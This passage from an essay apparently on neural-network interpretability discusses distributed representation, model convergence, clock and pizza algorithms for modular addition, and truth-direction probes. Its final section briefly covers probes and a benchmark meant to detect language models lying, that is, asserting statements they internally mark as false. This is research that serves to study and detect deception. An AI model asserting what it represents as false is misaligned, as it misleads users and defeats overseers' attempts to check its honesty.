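Ramsey and colleagues had used the work of Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, to describe these networks. Smolensky thought that the networks' units encode features finer than our everyday concepts. In a 1995 reply, he treated a network's weights together as a vector and argued that facts about this vector can explain what the network does, even if no single weight means anything.

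A network much simpler than Network A illustrates the idea. It has four inputs, one output and no hidden units, and its output is the product of its weights with the code for a sentence. An output of 1 means "true" and −1 means "false". The three sentences are:

| Sentence | Code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1, 1, 1) | true |
| Q | (1, −1, 1, −1) | false |
| R | (1, 1, −1, −1) | true |

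To store them, we add a quarter of the code for each true sentence and subtract a quarter of the code for the false one. This gives the weights (0.25, 0.75, −0.25, 0.25). The outputs for P, Q and R are then 1, −1 and 1, as they should be.

To make the network forget R, we subtract the quarter of R's code that we added, which leaves weights of (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). All four weights have changed by the same amount, but the outputs for P and Q are still 1 and −1, while the output for R is now 0. The network stored R as a vector spread over every weight, and we could remove that vector on its own.

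Stored information can also have no effect on the output. When P is the input, all four weights are used, but R's share of them contributes 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 to the output. Clouseau's case seemed to require this distinction between storing information and using it.

The trick works because the product of any two of these codes is zero. The codes in Network A overlap. The code for "Cats have fur" is exactly the code for "Dogs have fur" plus the code for "Cats have paws" minus the code for "Dogs have paws". In a network without hidden units, the totals for the four sentences must satisfy the same sum, so changing the first would change at least one of the others. The overlap also explains how such a network could get "Cats have legs" right without being trained on it, since the network does not store its sentences separately. Because Network A has hidden units, its totals need not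 satisfy the sum exactly, so we would need an experiment to find out whether a single sentence could be removed from it.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a concrete network as a counterexample. They took the original argument to assume that activating the units and connections that encode one representation also activates every other representation they encode. According to Egan, their network spreads a representation over many parts, yet one can add or delete it individually. Defenders of the original argument answered that this model has no parts that are really distributed and also really act separately.

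Ramsey and colleagues conceded from the start that finding a hidden code with separable sentences would seriously undermine their case. They compared such a code to a word processor, which may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still be able to erase it. They thought it was up to their critics to find one. The vector example shows that the weights can look hopelessly mixed even when such a code exists, so looking at the weights is a poor way to tell whether a network has one.

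### Comparing states in networks of different sizes

In making his point about NETtalk, Clark compared networks with the same number of hidden units. The philosopher Paul Churchland had suggested more generally that an activation pattern's meaning depends on its position among the network's other patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that brains differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons are connected. A point in a two-dimensional space has no counterpart in a three-dimensional one, so it is unclear what would make a state in one network the same as a state in another.

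Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) answered that we can compare the distances between states instead of their positions. Here are invented activations for three inputs in two networks:

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 8) |
| cats | (1, 4) | (3, 6, 14) |
| fish | (5, 1) | (8, 4, 0) |

No unit in one network resembles any unit in the other. But in Network 1, the distance from dogs to cats is 3, from dogs to fish 4, and from cats to fish 5. In Network 2, the corresponding distances are 9, 12 and 15, each three times as large, so the two sets of distances correlate perfectly. In a third network with distances of 5, 4 and 3, the correlation with Network 1 would be −1, with cats nearer to fish than to dogs.

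Three distances can easily agree by luck, but this is much less likely with 100 inputs, which give 4,950 pairwise distances. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colours, using different codes for the colours and different numbers of hidden units, and found that the distances correlated strongly across networks. Churchland thought this answered the first objection.

Fodor and Lepore's second objection was that similarity can't do everything a theory of meaning must do. Three shades of blue could also lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5, so we couldn't tell from those distances that one set of points is about animals. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem because they know which input produced each point. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón raised another difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a deep problem for any theory of this sort. Two people may know very different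 things about their grandmothers. If everything they know affects the pattern, their patterns for "grandmother" will not match, even though we would say they have the same concept.

### Whether large models converge

Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned one task. Minyoung Huh and colleagues went much further in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), proposing that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's cave, with pictures and sentences likened to shadows of the same things.

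Huh and colleagues' main test compares neighbours instead of distances. They gave about a thousand pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Better language models scored higher, but the best reached only about 0.16. That is far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance (ten items out of a thousand), but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

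Later evidence is mixed. In "Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues studied models that turn passages of text into vectors for search. They trained a system to translate one model's vectors into another's without data on which vectors came from the same passage. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors' *cosine similarity* with the correct ones reached 0.92, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. The arrangement of the vectors alone must therefore have been distinctive enough to match them up. This partly answers the worry about shades of blue, at least for systems that have all learned from large amounts of human text. That shared source is also the obvious explanation for the agreement.

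Fabian Gröger and colleagues were more sceptical in "Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2026), finding that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. One reason is that when a layer has many more units than there are test items, even random points lie at nearly equal distances from one another, so unrelated networks look alike. Another is that researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items many times to see what score chance would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

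Large models may therefore all place dogs near cats but differ in how far away they place fish. This modest uniformity across systems concerns how networks arrange concepts, not how they use the arrangement. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study the further question of whether separate training runs yield the same individual features.

### Separate propositions in language models

A network could place "dogs" near "fur" without believing that dogs have fur. In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers argued that researchers should try to explain artificial networks in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. An ideal method would keep a running log of everything a system believes and wants.

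According to Tsvetkov's draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Chalmers holds that, roughly, activations encode what a system is currently thinking, while weights store its standing beliefs. This view assigns a different role to each of the two candidates that Ramsey and colleagues rejected. Activation patterns no longer have to last for years, but the weights still have to store propositions in a way that lets each one have separate effects.

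Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) changed the weights in one layer of a language model so that it gave Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, even when they rephrased the question. The change left most unrelated facts intact. Their edit works much like forgetting R. It adds a pattern, spread over the whole layer, that has a large effect when the input resembles "the Eiffel Tower" and little effect otherwise. This is the sort of covert, separable storage that Ramsey and colleagues challenged their critics to find.

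Meng and colleagues had also tried to find where the model stores a fact, but Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that this location hardly predicts which layer is best to edit. An edit may therefore override a fact from somewhere else instead of rewriting it where it was stored. Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often fail to draw the consequences of an edit. For example, a model might place the tower in Rome and still name France as its country. The edit could still be a change of belief, since Henry too can learn that his keys are in the refrigerator and go on searching the bedroom. But people are usually better at drawing simple consequences.

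A language model may also have more than one mechanism that produces the same answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models learn facts by connecting features, so that a feature for Michael Jordan leads to one for basketball players. But they also describe "parallel mechanisms" as a reason to think that machine understanding is very unlike ours. If several mechanisms supply the same fact, deleting one may change nothing, and deleting all of them is not like removing a single belief.

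Tsvetkov's main objection is that evidence from probes may show only that a network has the ingredients of a proposition. The probe may supply the rest, as with Goedecke's mind-reader and the German verbs. For example, if a network stores 3 in one unit and 2 in another, a probe can subtract them and classify three as greater than two, even if the network never compares them.

Chalmers' example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to decode from its activations which squares held which discs. Tsvetkov replies that the probes might be combining separate information about places and colours. But Li and colleagues also altered the activations so that the probes' output matched a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on that board. So the network uses the information,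 which the toy network with two numbers need not do.

That still doesn't settle which proposition the network represents. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple linear probes work well on this network if they test whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. These are different propositions, because a black disc belongs to the player about to move only on Black's turns. A researcher who finds a successful probe for one can therefore miss that the network keeps track of the other. Tsvetkov also warns of an explosion of interpretations. The same activations that indicate a black disc on a square also indicate that the square is not empty and that it does not hold a white disc, and a log that listed all of these as separate beliefs would soon be too long to explain anything.

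## Networks that learn modular addition

A meeting that starts at ten o'clock and lasts three hours ends at one. Adding hours on a clock is called *modular addition*, and on a twelve-hour dial it means subtracting 12 whenever a sum goes past 12. The task is useful for comparing networks because researchers can test every possible sum and already know several ways to work out the answer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that different networks can get every sum right by different computations.

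The dial had 59 hours, numbered from 0 to 58. A network receives two numbers and produces a score for every number on the dial, and the number with the highest score is its answer. Each number has its own vector, which training adjusts along with the weights. After training, these vectors often form circles when plotted in a suitable plane. On a circle with a *frequency* of 1, the numbers are in their usual order, as on a clock. On a circle with a frequency of 17, each number is 17/59 of a turn from the one before. One network had three main circles, with frequencies of 3, 17 and 44.

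### The clock and the pizza

On a twelve-hour dial with a frequency of 1, each hour is 30°, so 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine of each angle give the vectors (0, 1) for 3 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.

The *clock* computation, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier network, adds the two angles. The network has vectors instead of angles, but two formulas from trigonometry give the vector of the sum:

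cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0 × (−0.87) − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 1 × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = −0.87

The vector (−0.5, −0.87) is at 240°, which is 8 on the dial. To score a candidate answer *c*, the network multiplies this vector by the vector for *c*. If *a* and *b* are the inputs and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score is

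cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The *pizza* computation averages the two vectors instead. The average of 3 and 5 is (−0.43, 0.75), a point inside the circle in the direction of 4. For 9 and 11, which also add up to 8, the average is in the opposite direction, towards 10. The averages for the answer 8 therefore all lie on one line through the centre, and the region around each such line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The network has to treat both ends of a line alike, which it can do by taking absolute values. The score is then approximately

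|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the clock's score multiplied by the length of the average. For 3 and 5, the length is |cos(−30°)|, or 0.87. For 3 and 9, it is |cos(−90°)|, or 0.

| Sum | Candidate answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 5 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 | −1 | −0.87 |
| 3 + 9 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 + 9 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
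| 3 + 9 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails on 3 + 9 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the dial. The same is true of 1 and 7, and of 2 and 8, even though these pairs have different sums. The network then has to rely on circles with other frequencies. At a frequency of 2, for example, 3 and 9 are in the same place, and the extra factor is 1. But the possible answers 12 and 6 are also in the same place, so they get the same score. On a twelve-hour dial, every odd frequency puts 3 opposite 9 and every even frequency puts 12 and 6 in the same place, so these scores can only narrow the answer down to 12 or 6.

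A dial with 59 hours avoids this problem because no two numbers are exactly opposite. For 3 + 32, the extra factor is only about 0.03 at frequency 1 but almost 1 at frequency 2, so adding the scores from several circles can still give the right answer.

### How to tell which one a network uses

Zhong and colleagues first tested how the scores respond to small changes in the input vectors. The pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so a small change to either one should have the same effect. The clock multiplies them, so the effects should usually differ. For example, adding 1 to either 3 or 5 raises their average by 0.5, but adding 1 to the 3 raises their product by 5, while adding 1 to the 5 raises it by 3. On a scale where 1 means the two effects point in the same direction, the result was 0.99 for one network and 0.33 for another.

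They also tested whether the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs, as the pizza formula implies. This dependence was much stronger in the network that had scored 0.99.

Finally, they removed everything from the input vectors except one circle. The suspected pizza network then got only 32.8% of sums right, and it got none right when the inputs were certain distances apart. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The suspected clock network still got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

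A network's design largely determines which computation it learns. The clock needs multiplication, which *attention* can provide. Attention is the part of a transformer, the usual kind of language model, that calculates from the input how much weight each position gets. Zhong and colleagues trained many small transformers that mixed ordinary attention with constant weights in different proportions. Those with mostly constant weights tended to learn the pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention the clock, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. Some networks may use the clock for some circles and the pizza for others.

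These results apply only to networks whose vectors form circles. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had such vectors, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the vectors formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis. Networks may therefore learn to add in ways other than the clock and the pizza.

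### One algorithm behind both

Two years later, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compared them to versions of a level-by-level graph search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list.

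Their algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. We can use it to add 3 and 5 on a twelve-hour dial. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It leaves no remainder when divided by 4, so the answer must be 4, 8 or 12. Only 8 is in both groups, which are called *cosets*. The method works because 12 is the product of 3 and 4, which have no common factor.

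We can't divide up 59 like this because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks instead use *approximate cosets*, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle at a given frequency. At frequency 1, the nearest neighbours of 8 are 7 and 9. At frequency 2, they are 37 and 38, because each step is 2/59 of a turn, so 29 steps fall just short of a full turn and 30 go just past it. A unit that responds to numbers near 8 on one circle narrows the input to several candidates, but only 8 is a close match on both circles.

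To test this, McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the input of each unit in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. In the first layer, the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* of the same frequency was usually a very good fit. Replacing the units with the fitted waves usually did not make the network less accurate.

They also proved that a network needs few frequencies. Suppose its frequencies are random and it adds up the scores cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for all of them. According to their formula, four frequencies on a 59-hour dial give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score, and eight are enough on a 5,900-hour dial. The number of frequencies should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the dial's size, as it did in all three kinds of network.

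### Whether the abstract algorithm restores uniformity

A network could add correctly without fitting this common description. For example, it could memorise all 3,481 sums on the 59-hour dial, or add the numbers normally and then subtract 59 if necessary. The description also led to a finding about 66-hour dials, where some frequencies produce exact cosets. All the kinds of network that McCracken and colleagues tried learned those frequencies more often than others.

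But some of the agreement comes from the definitions. An approximate coset can be as large as the whole dial, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit whose response follows a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Finding that the units respond to approximate cosets therefore adds nothing new once we know that they follow waves. The result about the number of frequencies has a similar limitation, because it adds up clock scores and leaves out the factor that distinguishes the pizza.

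Some differences also remain in McCracken and colleagues' own data. Sums of separate waves in *a* and *b* are enough to describe every layer of networks without attention, but describing the later layers of transformers also requires waves in *a* + *b*. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input vectors learn every available frequency (29 on a 59-hour dial) instead of a handful. The researchers don't know why adding a layer or trainable vectors reduces the number of frequencies.

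Most importantly, we can't predict from the abstract algorithm alone which sums will fail when someone removes all but one circle. We also need to know whether the network averages its inputs or multiplies them. The clock and the pizza need similar numbers of frequencies but break down differently. The locked boxes with the ball and the switch likewise behaved differently only when someone tilted them.

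### Many explanations of one small network

So far we have assumed that each network has one correct explanation at a given level of detail. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

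They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to label every unit in each circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total.

To see how this can happen, suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit computes OR if we count every activation above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we count only those above 0.7. Its activation distinguishes three cases, but each label merges two of them. Part of the large total may therefore come from forcing graded activations into two values rather than from any deep ambiguity in the network.

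Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could hold their intermediate results. They required *causal alignment*, meaning that changing an intermediate result in the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding units in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So interventions that seem to confirm one algorithm may also confirm its rival.

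The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after about four gates. Nobody can run the same search on a large language model, so it is unclear how bad the problem is there.

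Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not mind having several explanations. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for a realist who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses, because the usual tests don't single one out.

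### When the mapping does the work

Causal alignment depends on a mapping, a rule that translates activations into the variables of an algorithm. Researchers usually require this rule to be linear, so that each variable corresponds to one or more directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. These include that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible output, each layer has activations that lead to it.

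This is because the mapping can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to an XOR network happen to give one unit activations of 0.2, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.9, respectively. A mapping can translate 0.7 and 1.1 as "different" and the other two as "same", whether or not the network compares its inputs. To intervene, the mapping computes the answer the algorithm would give and selects an activation from which the rest of the network happens to produce that answer. Similarly, unrestricted links allowed a single latent number to encode any pattern of decisions.

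Sutter and colleagues found such mappings in practice. They used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. They matched this algorithm to language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. With flexible mappings, the match was essentially perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

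Linear mappings did much worse on random models. For the largest model, their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own improvement at the task and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. This makes linear mappings look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Linear mappings sometimes scored better than the model itself, so they too may add something that isn't in the model. They will also miss any information that a network stores non-linearly.

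One remedy is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping did poorly. This suggests the mapping had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for all names.

Another option is to restrict mappings for a reason that doesn't depend on the algorithm we hope to find. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes such a restriction for probes. We can rotate, stretch or shift a layer's activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, so that the network computes exactly what it did before. The set of permitted probes should therefore stay the same after such a change. The set of linear probes meets this condition, but the set of probes that each read a single unit doesn't, because a rotation mixes the units. The set of all possible probes also meets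 it, so researchers still have to keep their probes simple.

### Tangled and orderly drawings

Even if many explanations fit one network, two networks that produce the same output can differ clearly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Each network receives a pixel's position, as two coordinates and a distance from the centre, and produces three numbers for the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so we can see everything it does. Researchers can also draw a picture of each hidden unit's activations.

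One of the networks, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, while an algorithm varied the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues trained another network in the conventional way, by back-propagation, until it drew the same skull. The outputs matched, but the Picbreeder network's hidden units built the skull from recognisable regularities such as symmetry, while the trained network's hidden units were disorganised.

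Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* if it handles one concept in several disconnected places, and *entangled* if things that should be independent affect one another. Suppose a drawing of a face has one eye three units left of the midline and the other three units right. An orderly network might calculate distance from the midline once and darken pixels where it is close to 3. Changing the 3 to a 4 then moves both eyes outwards. A fractured network might have a separate mechanism for each eye, so changing a number in one mechanism moves only that eye. If the network is also entangled, the same change might distort the jaw.

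Paul and Lena differed over the word "bald" in the same way, but here researchers can inspect and change both systems. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the Picbreeder networks often produced meaningful variations on the picture, and the conventionally trained networks were much worse at this.

The comparison doesn't show that conventional training was the cause, because Picbreeder differed from it in several ways. It had no fixed target picture, let its networks grow and kept what people liked. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models are also fractured and entangled. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes a further test with the Picbreeder networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The test repeatedly retrains networks to switch between variations of a picture. The hypothesis is that orderly networks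 will forget less than fractured ones when the variations follow the picture's regularities, but that both kinds will forget when the change is arbitrary, such as an X painted on one side.

### What fixes the level of description

As with human and octopus eyes, whether the clock and the pizza count as the same depends on what we want to predict:

| What we want to predict | What we need to know | Are the clock and the pizza alike? |
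|---|---|---|
| The answers of an intact network | That it adds correctly on a 59-hour dial | Yes |
| How many frequencies it needs on a larger dial | That it combines approximate cosets | Yes |
| Which sums fail if only one circle is left | Whether it averages or multiplies | No |
| What happens if one weight changes | The weights themselves | No, and two clocks may differ as well |

McCracken and colleagues complain that researchers rarely say at what level they expect networks to be alike. They cite the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical means of carrying out that algorithm. They place their own abstract algorithm at the level of the problem. But every network that adds correctly solves the same problem, even if it has memorised all the sums, and their algorithm specifies more than the problem. Marr's three levels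 are therefore too coarse to settle the dispute, which is about two descriptions of how networks add.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that a theory should work at "the right level of resolution", since a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They also suggest that we can use behaviour shared by many networks to identify what needs explaining. This is reasonable advice for building a general theory, but if we chose our level that way, we could not then use it to argue that networks are uniform, because we would already have ignored their differences.

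We can avoid this circularity by listing the effects and interventions that matter before we compare the networks. The list should come from what someone needs to know, such as which answers will go wrong if an engineer removes part of the network to save memory. We then use the least detailed description that predicts everything on the list. We also have to fix the permitted mappings in advance and test them on new inputs, because a flexible enough mapping could otherwise make any description succeed.

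Our interests determine which question we ask about uniformity, but not the answer. An engineer who plans to remove all but one circle from each of her networks may hope that they will all work equally well afterwards, but find that the pizza networks get some sums wrong that the clock networks get right.

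## Truth directions in language models

The networks that add hours on a dial have only one task, and researchers can test them on every possible sum. A language model processes statements about cities, medicines, numbers and fictional characters, too many to list. Some researchers think that a model nevertheless has one inner state that marks any statement as true or false. They usually look for a *truth direction*, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, whatever their subject.

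A network with a truth direction would compute afresh whether to mark each statement as true or false. The direction itself would not store particular beliefs, so finding one would not establish propositional modularity. Researchers hope to use truth directions to detect lies, because a model that asserts a statement while marking it as false is presumably insincere.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. This definition doesn't require a hidden internal state. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) look for belief inside the network because, they argue, behaviour gives too little evidence about large language models (LLMs), which only produce text and can't collect winnings from a bet. Smolin and Wilder weaken this argument by successfully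 predicting bets and decisions from one number, but their result doesn't show what is inside the network.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees. The better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like.

*Accuracy* means that the state mostly matches the facts on questions the model should be able to answer, such as whether Paris is in France. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and only true beliefs would do that. The requirement resembles the *principle of charity* in the philosophy of language. We could not start interpreting a stranger's language without assuming that she is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining.

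*Coherence* means that the beliefs we read off are roughly consistent, extend to combinations of sentences and don't change when a sentence is rephrased. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. *Uniformity* means that the same state, decoded in the same way, marks truth in every subject area. *Use* means that the model relies on the state to produce its output, as a person relies on a belief in deciding what to say.

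Accuracy and use resemble two of Jacqueline Harding's conditions for a representation, which were discussed earlier with the toy network for tense. Harding also requires that misrepresentation be possible. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this requirement redundant for truth, since any state that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly. None of Harding's conditions corresponds to coherence or uniformity.

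High accuracy on one set of sentences is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected true and false sentences about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and trained small networks to distinguish them using a language model's activations. These probes did well even on a subject that was not in their training data. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested this kind of probe on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On common facts, negation reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data did not solve the problem.

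A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about almost every negated sentence, but these probes were right about roughly half of them, about what guessing would achieve. Researchers also can't, by choosing better sentences, rule out every other property that a probe might be detecting instead of truth. They need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and such sentences tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

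Coherence alone is too weak as well. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without telling them which sentences were true. They gave a model a sentence and its negation, and the probe turned the activations for each into a number between 0 and 1. If the numbers are *p* and *q*, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. The pair 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.16, while 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01. The probe therefore learns to give extreme numbers even when the model is unsure, so we can't read these numbers as the model's degrees of confidence.

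Any property that belongs to exactly one sentence of each pair, such as being what most Westerners believe, would also get a low score. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on plain facts and their negations, the probes reached low scores but were only 50% to 57% accurate.

### How negation misleads a probe

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler kind of probe in "The Geometry of Truth" (2023). They averaged a model's activations over true statements and over false ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the truth direction. Their directions often worked on statements about other subjects too. But the direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" differed from the direction for negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this difference as weak evidence against uniformity.

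Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in "Truth is Universal" (2024). They found that true and false statements differ along two directions, and that negation reverses one of them. A toy version needs only two units:

| Statement | Truth | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | −1 | −1 | −2 |
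| Paris is not in Spain | true | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | false | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With only the first two statements as data, the difference between the averages is (2, 2), so the probe adds the two units. It separates those two statements but gives 0 for both negated ones. With all four statements, the average is (1, 0) for the true ones and (−1, 0) for the false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the probe uses only unit 1 and classifies all four correctly. Unit 2 registers whether the sentence would be true without the word "not".

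On this account, the network has a common truth direction, but the first probe failed because affirmative sentences alone could not separate that direction from the other one. The account doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, since some of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were also trained on negated sentences. However, those sentences were all about companies, and affirmative sentences greatly outnumbered them.

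Model size also seems to matter. In a comment on the post *How well do truth probes generalise*, one of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* reports that probes generalised better in larger models of the LLaMA-2 family, which ranges from 7 to 70 billion weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

### One way of reading every subject

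Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires a system to mark truth in the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers, and the qualities that make someone good at a job. Suppose a unit has the value 1 for true statements about cities and −1 for false ones, but the reverse for statements about numbers. The same unit marks truth for both subjects, but we have to know the subject to read it. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two decoding schemes.

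Herrmann and Levinstein expect actual models to lie between two extremes. At one, a single direction at a single layer would mark truth for every sentence. At the other, no direction would work consistently even within a narrow subject.

Their main reason for the criterion is practical. We most want to know what a model believes about questions whose answers we don't know, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins. We can't train a probe on such questions, because nobody can label the data. A probe trained on statements about cities and numbers can help only if the model represents truth the same way for these questions.

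Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the methods available for reading it. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more logically complex sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because the network has to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B". If we could predict the right layer for each sentence, we would have one method for all of them, and Herrmann and Levinstein would call the representation highly uniform. They expect tools such as sparse autoencoders to let us read more in this way.

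Oddly, this means that a state becomes more belief-like when someone publishes a better decoding method, although nothing in the model has changed. Herrmann and Levinstein can accept this because they are asking when it is helpful to think of a state as a belief. Someone who thinks there is a fact about what the model believes can't accept it unless they treat uniformity as evidence of belief rather than as part of what belief is.

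What counts as one method also needs a limit. A program could recognise the subject of a sentence and then look up a separate direction for that subject. This is one method in the sense that it is one program, but we could not use it to learn anything about multivitamins unless its list already had an entry for them. Given the practical reason for the criterion, the method must also work on subjects that its designers did not use to build it.

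### Tests on new subjects

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found little uniformity. They had three fairly small models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was correct from the activations at its end. Probes trained on one set of general knowledge questions also worked on others, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh did not solve the problem.

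These probes were used to detect whether answers were correct, which can differ from whether the model takes them to be true. If a model confidently names the wrong capital, an accurate probe for its beliefs should classify the answer as true. An arithmetic mistake may also involve different internal states from a partly remembered fact. The result is therefore more direct evidence against a universal detector of errors than against a universal marker of truth.

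Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used ready-made statements and a much larger model, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3. The five kinds of statement concerned definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and also did well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on facts such as the boiling point of water can help determine whether Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.

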